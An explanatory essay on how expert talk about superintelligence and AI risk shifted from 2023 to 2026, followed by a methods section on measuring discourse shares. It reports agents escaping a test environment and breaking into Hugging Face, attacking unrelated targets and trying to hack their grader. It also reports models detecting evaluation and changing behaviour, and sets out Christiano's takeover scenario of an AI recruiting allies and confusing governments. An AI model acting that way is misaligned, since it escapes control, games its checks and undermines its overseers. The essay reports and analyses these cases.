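Two publications in April 2025 made the disagreement unusually clear. On 3 April the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its fast-takeoff scenario. On 15 April Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. People far outside the field read both. In May, three months after the Paris summit, Vance told a New York Times interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*.

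In June, Altman announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started. He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, though daily life so far felt much less strange than one would expect, and he cheerfully predicted robots and cheap energy. That month, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed once puzzles became complicated enough. Doubters such as the psychologist Gary Marcus took this as a rebuttal to such claims. Other researchers replied that some of the puzzles were impossible or needed longer answers than the models could give.

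Companies then began to use "superintelligence" in the names of their AI teams. Sutskever had already founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June 2025, and a month later wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November. These names increase superintelligence's share of attention whether or not anybody has changed their mind. They are weak evidence of belief, because companies competing for scarce researchers and investors have good reason to sound ambitious.

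The opponents of superintelligence became blunter too. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one, which would have forbidden something their companies were trying to build, or at least preparing for. Russell said it was not really a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures first. The statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed.

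A week earlier, David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI, had revived the charge of self-interest. He accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", by which he meant getting rules written that burden a company's rivals more than itself. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had compared AI to a mysterious creature. Amodei published a rebuttal within days.

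### A cooler winter

By then, several well-known AI developers were telling people to expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month later, Sutskever said that making models larger would no longer be enough, and estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. In December, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's earlier model had.

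The "cooling" was relative to the expectations of that spring. Ten years would have seemed very soon to most of the people Etzioni polled in 2016. Amodei, however, still thought that very powerful AI might be only a year or two away when he published another long warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026.

### July 2026: the employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers store and share code. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026), and the count later reached 1,171.

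The signatories said that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The employees asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than their text. Because the request was more limited, people could sign it for quite different reasons, which makes it hard to infer their beliefs from the list of names. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that *if* AI was going to be as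 transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about introducing it, most of which Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept.

The names are still remarkable because the signatories of the 2023 pause letter mostly came from outside the leading companies, whereas those of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic, including Amodei. Nobody has published how many employees saw *Pacing the Frontier* and declined to sign, so the share of the workforce that agreed with it is unknown.

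According to ABC7, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately answer. Altman said in a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Around the same time, he announced that the singularity had arrived and called it "awesome for the world". Hassabis had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

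### September 2026: warnings from inside Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years at the two companies combined, although Fortune's headline suggests that he spent them all at Anthropic. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he was at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares in the company by leaving.

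Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press than they used in private. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a reply from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that people building AI believe this, and put his own estimate of the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, which Coxon plainly doubted, but that it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence do what people want. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

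Claims from three people with inside knowledge are good evidence that such beliefs exist at Anthropic and OpenAI, but weak evidence of how common they are. The claims also differ. "Could happen in the next few years" is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand, while Hubinger's figure covers a decade and implies an almost 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone in that time. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have taken all three claims as predictions of doom by 2030.

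Amodei (2026) followed on Saturday with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. He gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

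He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would remove the legal obstacles. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing did not mean they would stop training models.

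Amodei also explained why he had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made "little sense". He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using the extra time to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. His view of what to do had changed a lot, and more than his view of whether the danger was real, since he had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

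Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. His advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would buy them more slowly if AI development slowed.

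### The objectors of 2026

Sacks thought the alarm was excessive, telling an interviewer "I think this is becoming a panic", as quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also thought it served someone's interests, and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Coxon had already said that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and the shares he gave up are some evidence against a financial motive, but he could still have coordinated with others.

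In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted the threat of lawsuits over harmful products to discipline them, and opposed requiring government approval for models. His advice answers the worry about regulatory capture, because a company that slows down alone gains no rule to use against its rivals, but it does not address the earlier claim by the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* that competition prevents anyone from slowing down alone.

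Alex Krasodomski of the London think tank Chatham House took a position between the two. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) accepts that Anthropic's warning deserves to be taken seriously, but argues that it should not be used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

LeCun, who by 2026 had left Meta and started AMI Labs, rejected the danger itself. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" failures of design and oversight. He said the test environments had leaked and the agents inside were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun added that people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant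 effective altruism, and called Amodei "deluded".

The insults reflect a disagreement about facts. Amodei says that the agents, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. If he is right, a better test environment would have contained the agents without correcting their behavior. On LeCun's account, competent engineers could have prevented the incident, and people can learn little from it about superintelligence. The two explanations can overlap, since an escape like this one requires both a flawed test environment and misbehaving agents.

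### Washington argues about a ban

Members of Congress reacted within days, though most of their leaders did not. The House had four working days left before its break for the November elections. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing. Solender counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch". His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, supported the requirement but added that "we need AI to flourish".

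Some politicians thought the warnings were wrong. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one.

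On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity.

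The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Depending on how a department applied that list, the ban could cover systems well below superintelligence. Amodei's essay implies that current models can already deceive people to a significant extent, so a bill aimed at future systems might also ban some that people were using in 2026.

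Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaigner, praised the two sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Sanders wanted presidential hopefuls to take up the issue at once.

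At the United Nations the day before, Trump had used the word for the opposite purpose. He said he would rather call the technology "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. A count of political speeches using the term that autumn would therefore include speeches by people who wanted to ban superintelligence and by people who wanted to get it first.

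### November 2026: Toronto and Beijing

Christiano gave his Hinton Lectures from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). He opened by describing a "high risk" of takeover within three years. According to Wells, he then put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as possible, and he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He hoped that governments would lower the odds by slowing development.

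He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Wells's subtitle turns this into a stronger claim, that AI will probably kill most of us. It is stronger because the most likely single cause of death can still be less likely than all the other causes combined.

On the second evening, Christiano described how an AI takeover might look from outside. In remarks reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or a technology company. On the third evening, he said AI systems are difficult to test because they can detect that they are being evaluated and already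 adjust their behaviour in response.

Days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the current path would lead within a year to a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. This estimate is about what AI could do by then, while his earlier coin-flip estimate is about what AI will have done within three years. Christiano had run AI safety at a US government institute before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he was hardly an outsider, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

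The September warnings had already drawn attention in China. Officials there had been preparing for some of the same dangers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that a safety framework from Beijing warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

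It is uncertain how much the essay reveals about policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". Meanwhile, Chinese laboratory leaders were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies had come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The official Chinese record of the meeting gives little further detail.

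The older quarrel continued nonetheless. On 22 November LeCun wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating dangers since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control". Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. LeCun had made nearly the same accusation in October 2023.

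The "dominant subject" in this table is a judgement from the events above, with no count of statements behind it.

| Period | Dominant subject | Occasion | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Extinction risk and future models | ChatGPT, two open letters, Bletchley summit | Gebru and Bender: real harms are happening now. Ng and LeCun: companies profit from fear |
| 2024 to February 2025 | Products, rules for their use, competition | SB 1047 veto, DeepSeek, Paris summit | Amodei: governments are wasting the time they have |
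| April to October 2025 | Superintelligence, as a forecast and a company goal | *AI 2027*, Altman's essay, Meta's new laboratory, call for a prohibition | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI is a normal technology. Sacks: fear-mongering |
| Turn of 2026 | Longer waits for AGI | Karpathy, Sutskever and revised forecasts | Amodei: very powerful AI may still be close |
| July to November 2026 | Automated AI research and loss of control | Hugging Face incident, employees' letter, Coxon's resignation | LeCun: bad engineering. Sacks: a panic. Huang: go faster |

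## How can a shift be measured in what experts write and say?

Open letters, summits and resignations are memorable, but they can give a misleading picture of what experts talk about in an ordinary week. One way to check is to count ordinary statements about AI, as researchers have done in newspapers, on Twitter, on a podcast and in the public records of politicians. Most of these researchers were asking a slightly different question, such as how the public sees AI, so their results need some interpretation before they can be applied to superintelligence.

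### From statements to a share

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI experts talked more about superintelligence in 2026 than in 2025. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the speakers, by a rule that somebody else could apply.
2. Collect what they wrote and said, from the same kinds of places in both years.
3. Decide what counts as talk of superintelligence, and label each statement accordingly.
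4. Divide the number of statements about superintelligence by the number about AI of any kind. This gives the attention share.
5. Compare the two years.
6. Read a random sample by hand to see how often the labels are wrong.

Deciding which passages are about superintelligence is difficult. A search for the word "superintelligence" would pick up news about hiring at Meta Superintelligence Labs but miss Amodei's "country of geniuses", which describes much the same thing. A researcher can search for a longer list of phrases, or have people or programs judge the meaning of each passage, but each of these choices changes the total.

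The result also depends on whether one counts paragraphs or articles. Suppose each paragraph about AI has an independent 5% chance of mentioning superintelligence. An article with two such paragraphs then has about a 10% chance of mentioning it, and an article with ten has about a 40% chance. If articles about AI get longer, the share of articles that mention superintelligence will rise even though the share of paragraphs stays at 5%.

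The hand check measures *precision*, the fraction of flagged statements that are about the subject, and *recall*, the fraction of statements about the subject that the method flags. A method needs very high precision to measure a rare subject. Suppose 200 of 10,000 statements about AI concern superintelligence. A program flags 160 of the 200, a respectable recall of 80%, but also wrongly flags only 2% of the other 9,800, or 196 statements. More than half of its flags are wrong, and the measured share is 3.6%, when the true share is 2%.

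Errors like these also make a change look smaller than it is. If the true number doubles to 400, the same program catches 320 and wrongly flags 192, so the reported share rises by less than half, to 5.1%.

### When the total moves and nobody has changed

Even with perfect labels, a different mix of speakers can produce a composition effect. In this invented example, academics devote 5% of their statements to superintelligence in both years, and company leaders and forecasters devote 40%:

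| | Statements by academics | Statements by company leaders and forecasters | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 80 | 20 | 12% |
| Year two | 50 | 50 | 22.5% |

In year one, the academics contribute 4 statements about superintelligence and the others contribute 8, so the share is 12 out of 100 statements. In year two, the academics contribute 2.5 on average and the others 20, so the share almost doubles to 22.5 out of 100, although nobody has changed emphasis.

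The usual remedy is to recalculate year two with year one's mix of speakers. Here that gives 12% again, so the whole rise was a composition effect. Real cases will be mixed. Suppose the academics had also become more interested, going from 5% to 10%. The year-two share would then be 25%, a rise of 13 points. With year one's mix it would be 16%, so 4 of the 13 points come from academics talking more about superintelligence and 9 from the new mix. (Holding year two's mix fixed instead gives 2.5 points and 10.5, so a careful researcher reports both.)

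The original 22.5% is still useful for studying what the public hears, because an audience in year two does hear more about superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether experts have changed.

Mentions of superintelligence can increase even as its share of the AI debate shrinks. If 100 out of 1,000 texts about AI mention superintelligence one year, and 1,000 out of 20,000 do so a few years later, mentions have risen tenfold but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. Commentators could truthfully cite these figures to show either that talk of superintelligence had grown rapidly or that experts had shifted towards other subjects. Writing about AI has grown so much since ChatGPT's release that a raw count of almost any AI subject will go up.

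### Thirty years of newspaper articles, read by people

The simplest way to label text is to pay people to read it. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did this with New York Times articles. They started with more than three million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

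Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph, at a total cost of $3,825. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes and fears it expressed on a fixed list. The fears included losing control of powerful AI and a "singularity" that harms humanity. Fast and Horvitz then calculated, for each fear, the share of each year's articles about AI that had at least one paragraph with that label.

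The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Using a share corrects for the growth in AI coverage, which rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, so the newspaper's coverage was not simply becoming more pessimistic. After 2010, the subject headings most closely tied to AI included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning".

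The tripling rests on very little text. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a couple of articles could noticeably change the figure for an early year. The scarcity also forced Fast and Horvitz to accept weak evidence for each label. They examined one fear closely, that of military uses of AI, to see how many of the three workers ought to agree:

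| Ticks required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

Requiring two workers to tick a paragraph would have removed every false label but lost two fifths of the real ones, so the researchers required only one. The 100% recall was guaranteed, because they looked for real cases only among paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. The workers may well have made more mistakes with loss of control than with killer drones, because it is a vaguer idea.

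One of their examples shows that such a measure can differ greatly from what experts believe. They illustrate the fear of losing control with a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit some AI research. This was evidently Horvitz's own AAAI panel, which was mostly skeptical of that danger. The label is correct because the article does discuss the fear, but anyone who read the rising line as a record of expert belief would count a skeptical panel as a sign of growing alarm.

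### Early topic models on Twitter

Paying people to read millions of texts is expensive, and they find only the subjects on their list. A topic model can find subjects without a list. The classic kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, counts the words in each text and ignores their order. It assumes that every text mixes a few topics and that every topic uses some words more than others, then searches for the topics that best explain which words appear together. The researcher chooses the number of topics, reads the most common words in each and names it.

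Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, used a topic model to compare experts with other people who tweeted about AI. They began with about 100 known experts, looked at whom those experts followed, and kept accounts whose biographies contained words such as "researcher" or "machine learning". This gave them 9,851 experts. The comparison group was about 33,000 people who had used one of four hashtags, such as #ai, in February 2017.

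The researchers set the number of topics at six. In early 2017, the general group tweeted most about how automation would affect the future, at 37% of tweets, while experts tweeted most about the technical side of building models, at 25%, followed by news of conferences and talks.

None of the six topics is superintelligence. The closest is one Manikonda and Kambhampati called "Myths & rise of AI", whose top words include "myths", "machines" and "rise", but also "internet", "language" and "read". With only six topics, a subject that takes up 1% of tweets will almost certainly be merged into a larger one. The general group's tweets also come from a single month, so the comparison can't show a trend.

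An earlier version of the same project, also titled *Tweeting AI*, shows how much the findings depend on who counts as an expert. In April, Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) took their experts from IBM's list of thirty "AI influencers", among them Elon Musk, Oren Etzioni and Gary Marcus, and concluded that ordinary users' tweets spread further than experts' tweets. By September, with the 9,851 accounts, the project had concluded instead that experts' tweets spread further.

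In both versions, the average expert tweet got about twice as many retweets as the average tweet from the general group. The versions differ in the share of tweets that were retweeted at all. That share was 35% for the thirty influencers, against 63% for the general group, and 72% for the larger group of experts, against 69%. Most of the influencers' tweets got no retweets, but a few got a great many, including one with 31,297. A researcher could find that experts attract more attention than the general group or less, depending on the list of experts and the statistic used.

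The larger list also has a weakness, because about half of its experts were unclassified. From their biographies, 35% were identified as working in industry, 10% as academics and 6% as students. Without knowing which groups the rest belonged to, nobody could correct a later comparison for a change in the mix of experts.

### Discourse atoms

Distinguishing discussion of superintelligence from discussion of robots and jobs requires a more precise method. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined two large collections of text with 57 interviews to map the *frames* people use for AI, meaning the ways of presenting it that convey to an audience what kind of thing it is and what matters about it.

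For the first collection, the researchers gathered English-language newspaper articles published worldwide from January 2018 to June 2024 that contained a term such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot", "big data" or "self-driving car". They removed very short and badly scanned articles, reducing the total from 530,445 to 371,312. Since an article may mention AI only in passing, they kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, about 84 words per article. The second collection was 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts, posted from January 2018 to 20 April 2023.

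They then built what computer scientists call *discourse atoms*, in four stages:

1. A program gives every word a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. "Driverless" ends up near "autonomous".
2. A second program looks for a limited set of directions in that space, the atoms, from which it can rebuild every word. Each word has to be roughly the sum of a few atoms in different amounts. In symbols, a word's vector *v* is approximately *a*₁*A*₁ + *a*₂*A*₂ + …, where the *A*s are atoms and almost all of the *a*s are zero.
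3. The program alternates between choosing the best few atoms for each word and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error.
4. The researchers read the words closest to each atom and give it a label.

A word can combine several atoms, which suits words with more than one meaning. "Chip" could combine an atom for processors with another for food. According to Anthis and colleagues, discourse atoms can also reach 100 or 200 topics, while the older method, latent Dirichlet allocation, usually stops giving sensible topics somewhere between ten and twenty.

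That is enough for superintelligence to nearly have a topic of its own. One Twitter atom, which the researchers labelled "Existential Risk", has "take_over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe_out" as its nearest words. Other atoms cover bias, hate speech, job replacement, European law and robot vacuum cleaners. The news collection has an atom labelled "X-risk Campaigns", but its nearest words include "autonomous_weapons" and "campaign_to_stop" as well as "doomsday". A campaign against weapons that armies may soon use and a warning about the end of humanity would both count toward it, so it would be a poor measure of talk about superintelligence.

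An appendix charts 36 of the Twitter frames over time. For each frame, Anthis and colleagues took up to fifty of its closest words, half of them fairly common and half very common, and plotted their frequency relative to the rest of the text. The charts therefore track vocabulary, and a rising line for a frame like "Existential Risk" would mean that words such as "destroy" and "utopia" had become more frequent in verified users' tweets about AI. Those words could come from a researcher's warning, a reply mocking it or a film review. Anthis and colleagues also chose the 36 frames from a much larger set for their general interest, so the lines do not add up to all AI talk.

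The mix of sources also affects the result. News articles focused relatively more on components of AI systems, such as smart speakers, and tweets on social issues. If a researcher added tweets to a newspaper study halfway through, interest in social issues would appear to rise even if it hadn't changed.

A newer problem with word counts is that chatbots now write some of the text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words typical of chatbots have become more common in news writing, while matched comparison words have not. The nearest words to the "Transformation" atom from the news collection include "transformative" and "fostering". If chatbots overuse those words, journalists could seem to be presenting AI as transformative more often only because they have started using it to write.

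### What the interviews add

Anthis and colleagues did 30 of their interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found their subjects through LinkedIn, by looking up who was attending online events about AI. The group includes managers, data scientists and software engineers as well as researchers, and half of the group lived in the United States. Most are practitioners rather than the kind of expert newspapers quote.

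The interviews suggest that people became more preoccupied with the speed of change. One manager who works on AI policy joked in 2023 that he was having difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". The researchers also identified three arguments in both the texts and the interviews: whether experts should design AI systems by rules or let them learn from data, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether developers should slow down or speed up.

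Because only 13 people gave interviews in both years, most of the comparison between 2021 and 2023 is between different people. Fourteen of the 2023 interviewees had first been invited in 2021 but agreed only once AI was in the headlines. By then, they may have been more excited or worried about AI than the people who had given interviews earlier. One researcher coded all the interviews, which is common in sociology but means there is no measure of whether a second researcher would have coded them the same way.

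Interviews can still explain silences that researchers would misread from text counts alone. A software engineer said in 2023 that he switches off completely when people use big words such as "catastrophic". In a collection of tweets he would appear to have no opinion about extreme risks, though he has quite a firm one.

### Extracting arguments with language models

Language models can identify what a speaker concludes and why, which goes further than counting words. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, applied them to almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast has interviewed many prominent figures in AI, often for two or three hours each.

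Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, worked separately on each guest. They first summarised what the guest had said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out the host. From the summary they extracted each conclusion and the premises behind it, sorting the premises into five kinds:

- a *fact*, about the present or the past;
- a *forecast* of what will happen;
- a *causal* claim, that one thing leads to another;
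- a *definition*;
- an *evaluation* of something as good or bad.

A third model, from OpenAI, compared the two results and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Three quarters of them depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models filled in these premises on the assumption that the speaker was making sense.

Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, with 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. That is about 11% of the total, compared with 6% for employment and 5% for human relationships. These percentages show roughly how much attention each topic got on one podcast. They are shares of the talk about AI's risks and effects, which excludes the many hours guests spend discussing how AI works.

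Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real conflicts. For each conflict, they identified the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

The yardstick is what one would expect if clashes fell evenly across everything people said. If 10% of the premises in two arguments are forecasts, then about 10% of the clashes should be over forecasts. On existential risk they were not spread evenly at all:

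| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements. The gaps are too large to be explained by which conclusions happened to be sampled. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the conclusions, forecasts were overrepresented by 11 to 19 percentage points.

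The arguments of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy show the reasoning behind the numbers. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, that people have found countermeasures to every earlier technology, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would require extremely complex software with no bugs, which nobody has produced, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

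Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so they have little to dispute about values, and they broadly agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. The first question is close to that of how fast takeoff will be. Answering it requires a forecast, so events could eventually prove one of them wrong, which could not happen if they only wanted different things.

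Values matter more in other debates about AI. When guests argued about AI companions, a third of their disagreements were about values, because people who accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness can still doubt that its company is worth having. That share was somewhat higher than expected, but the sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance. When guests disagreed about jobs, they mainly differed in their forecasts of whether new work will replace the old.

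### How far to trust the result

One objection to using transcripts is that they miss values speakers leave unsaid. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered many unstated evaluations, which made up 42.5% of all evaluations. They also cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months, which found that the experts differed mainly over forecasts and causes. This answers the objection fairly well, though the recovered values are the models' guesses.

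The design leaves out another kind of value conflict, over which subject deserves attention, because it matches optimists and pessimists on the same subject. Timnit Gebru, for example, complains that talk of extinction draws attention from exploited workers, and a comparison of views on extinction may barely register that complaint. The study is good evidence about why people disagree over existential risk once they are discussing it, but much weaker evidence about why some of them would rather discuss something else.

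The human checks were encouraging but narrow. Two doctoral students read the arguments that the models had extracted from thirty summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments and said the models had missed some arguments. By June 2026, after changes to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. These came from the same thirty summaries, so a fresh sample would have been a harder test. The students were checking the extraction, while the reported check on the later judgments about which premises clash is mainly how often the models' judgments matched, and different models can make the same mistake.

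Lex Fridman's tastes and the news both affect which guests he invites. If he invited more safety researchers after ChatGPT came out, talk of existential risk on the podcast would rise for the same reason as in the invented example of academics and company leaders. Koçak and colleagues pooled the eight years in their main comparisons because they were studying disagreement. But every episode has a date and a named guest, so someone could use the study's labels to calculate a yearly share and track guests who returned.

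### Keeping a record on named people

Following a fixed list of people avoids most composition effects. The US Congress is an easy place to try this because its members are known and often speak in public. Few of them are experts on AI, but the same methods would work on a list of people who are.

In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI*. He used one AI model to search the web for statements about AI by every member of Congress, and another to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. The work cost a few hundred dollars. Roe found about twenty members who took AGI seriously. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members. He describes the scores as noisy, though he checked many of the quotations and found very few errors.

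Ten months later, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, announced a similar record with a grade for each member. Forty-two senators in the incoming Congress and 120 members of the House got an A or a B, meaning that they had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade, but had not checked the House grades as thoroughly.

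The two counts of concern in Congress in 2026, about 20 members and later 162, measure different things, so they don't show that concern grew eightfold. Roe's twenty took AGI seriously, and several of them worried only about losing a race to China. Amram counted people who took catastrophic risk seriously, whatever they thought about AGI, and included newly elected senators. If a single strong statement is enough for a good grade, the number of good grades will also tend to grow as statements accumulate, even if members mention the subject no more often than before. The September warnings surely prompted many members to speak, but measuring the change properly would require applying Amram's grades to what the same people had said by January.

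For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026, journalist Anusha Mathur collected statements and bills from 256 members and classified each member's view of AI as critical, positive or mixed. She then emailed all of them to ask whether they agreed with her classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

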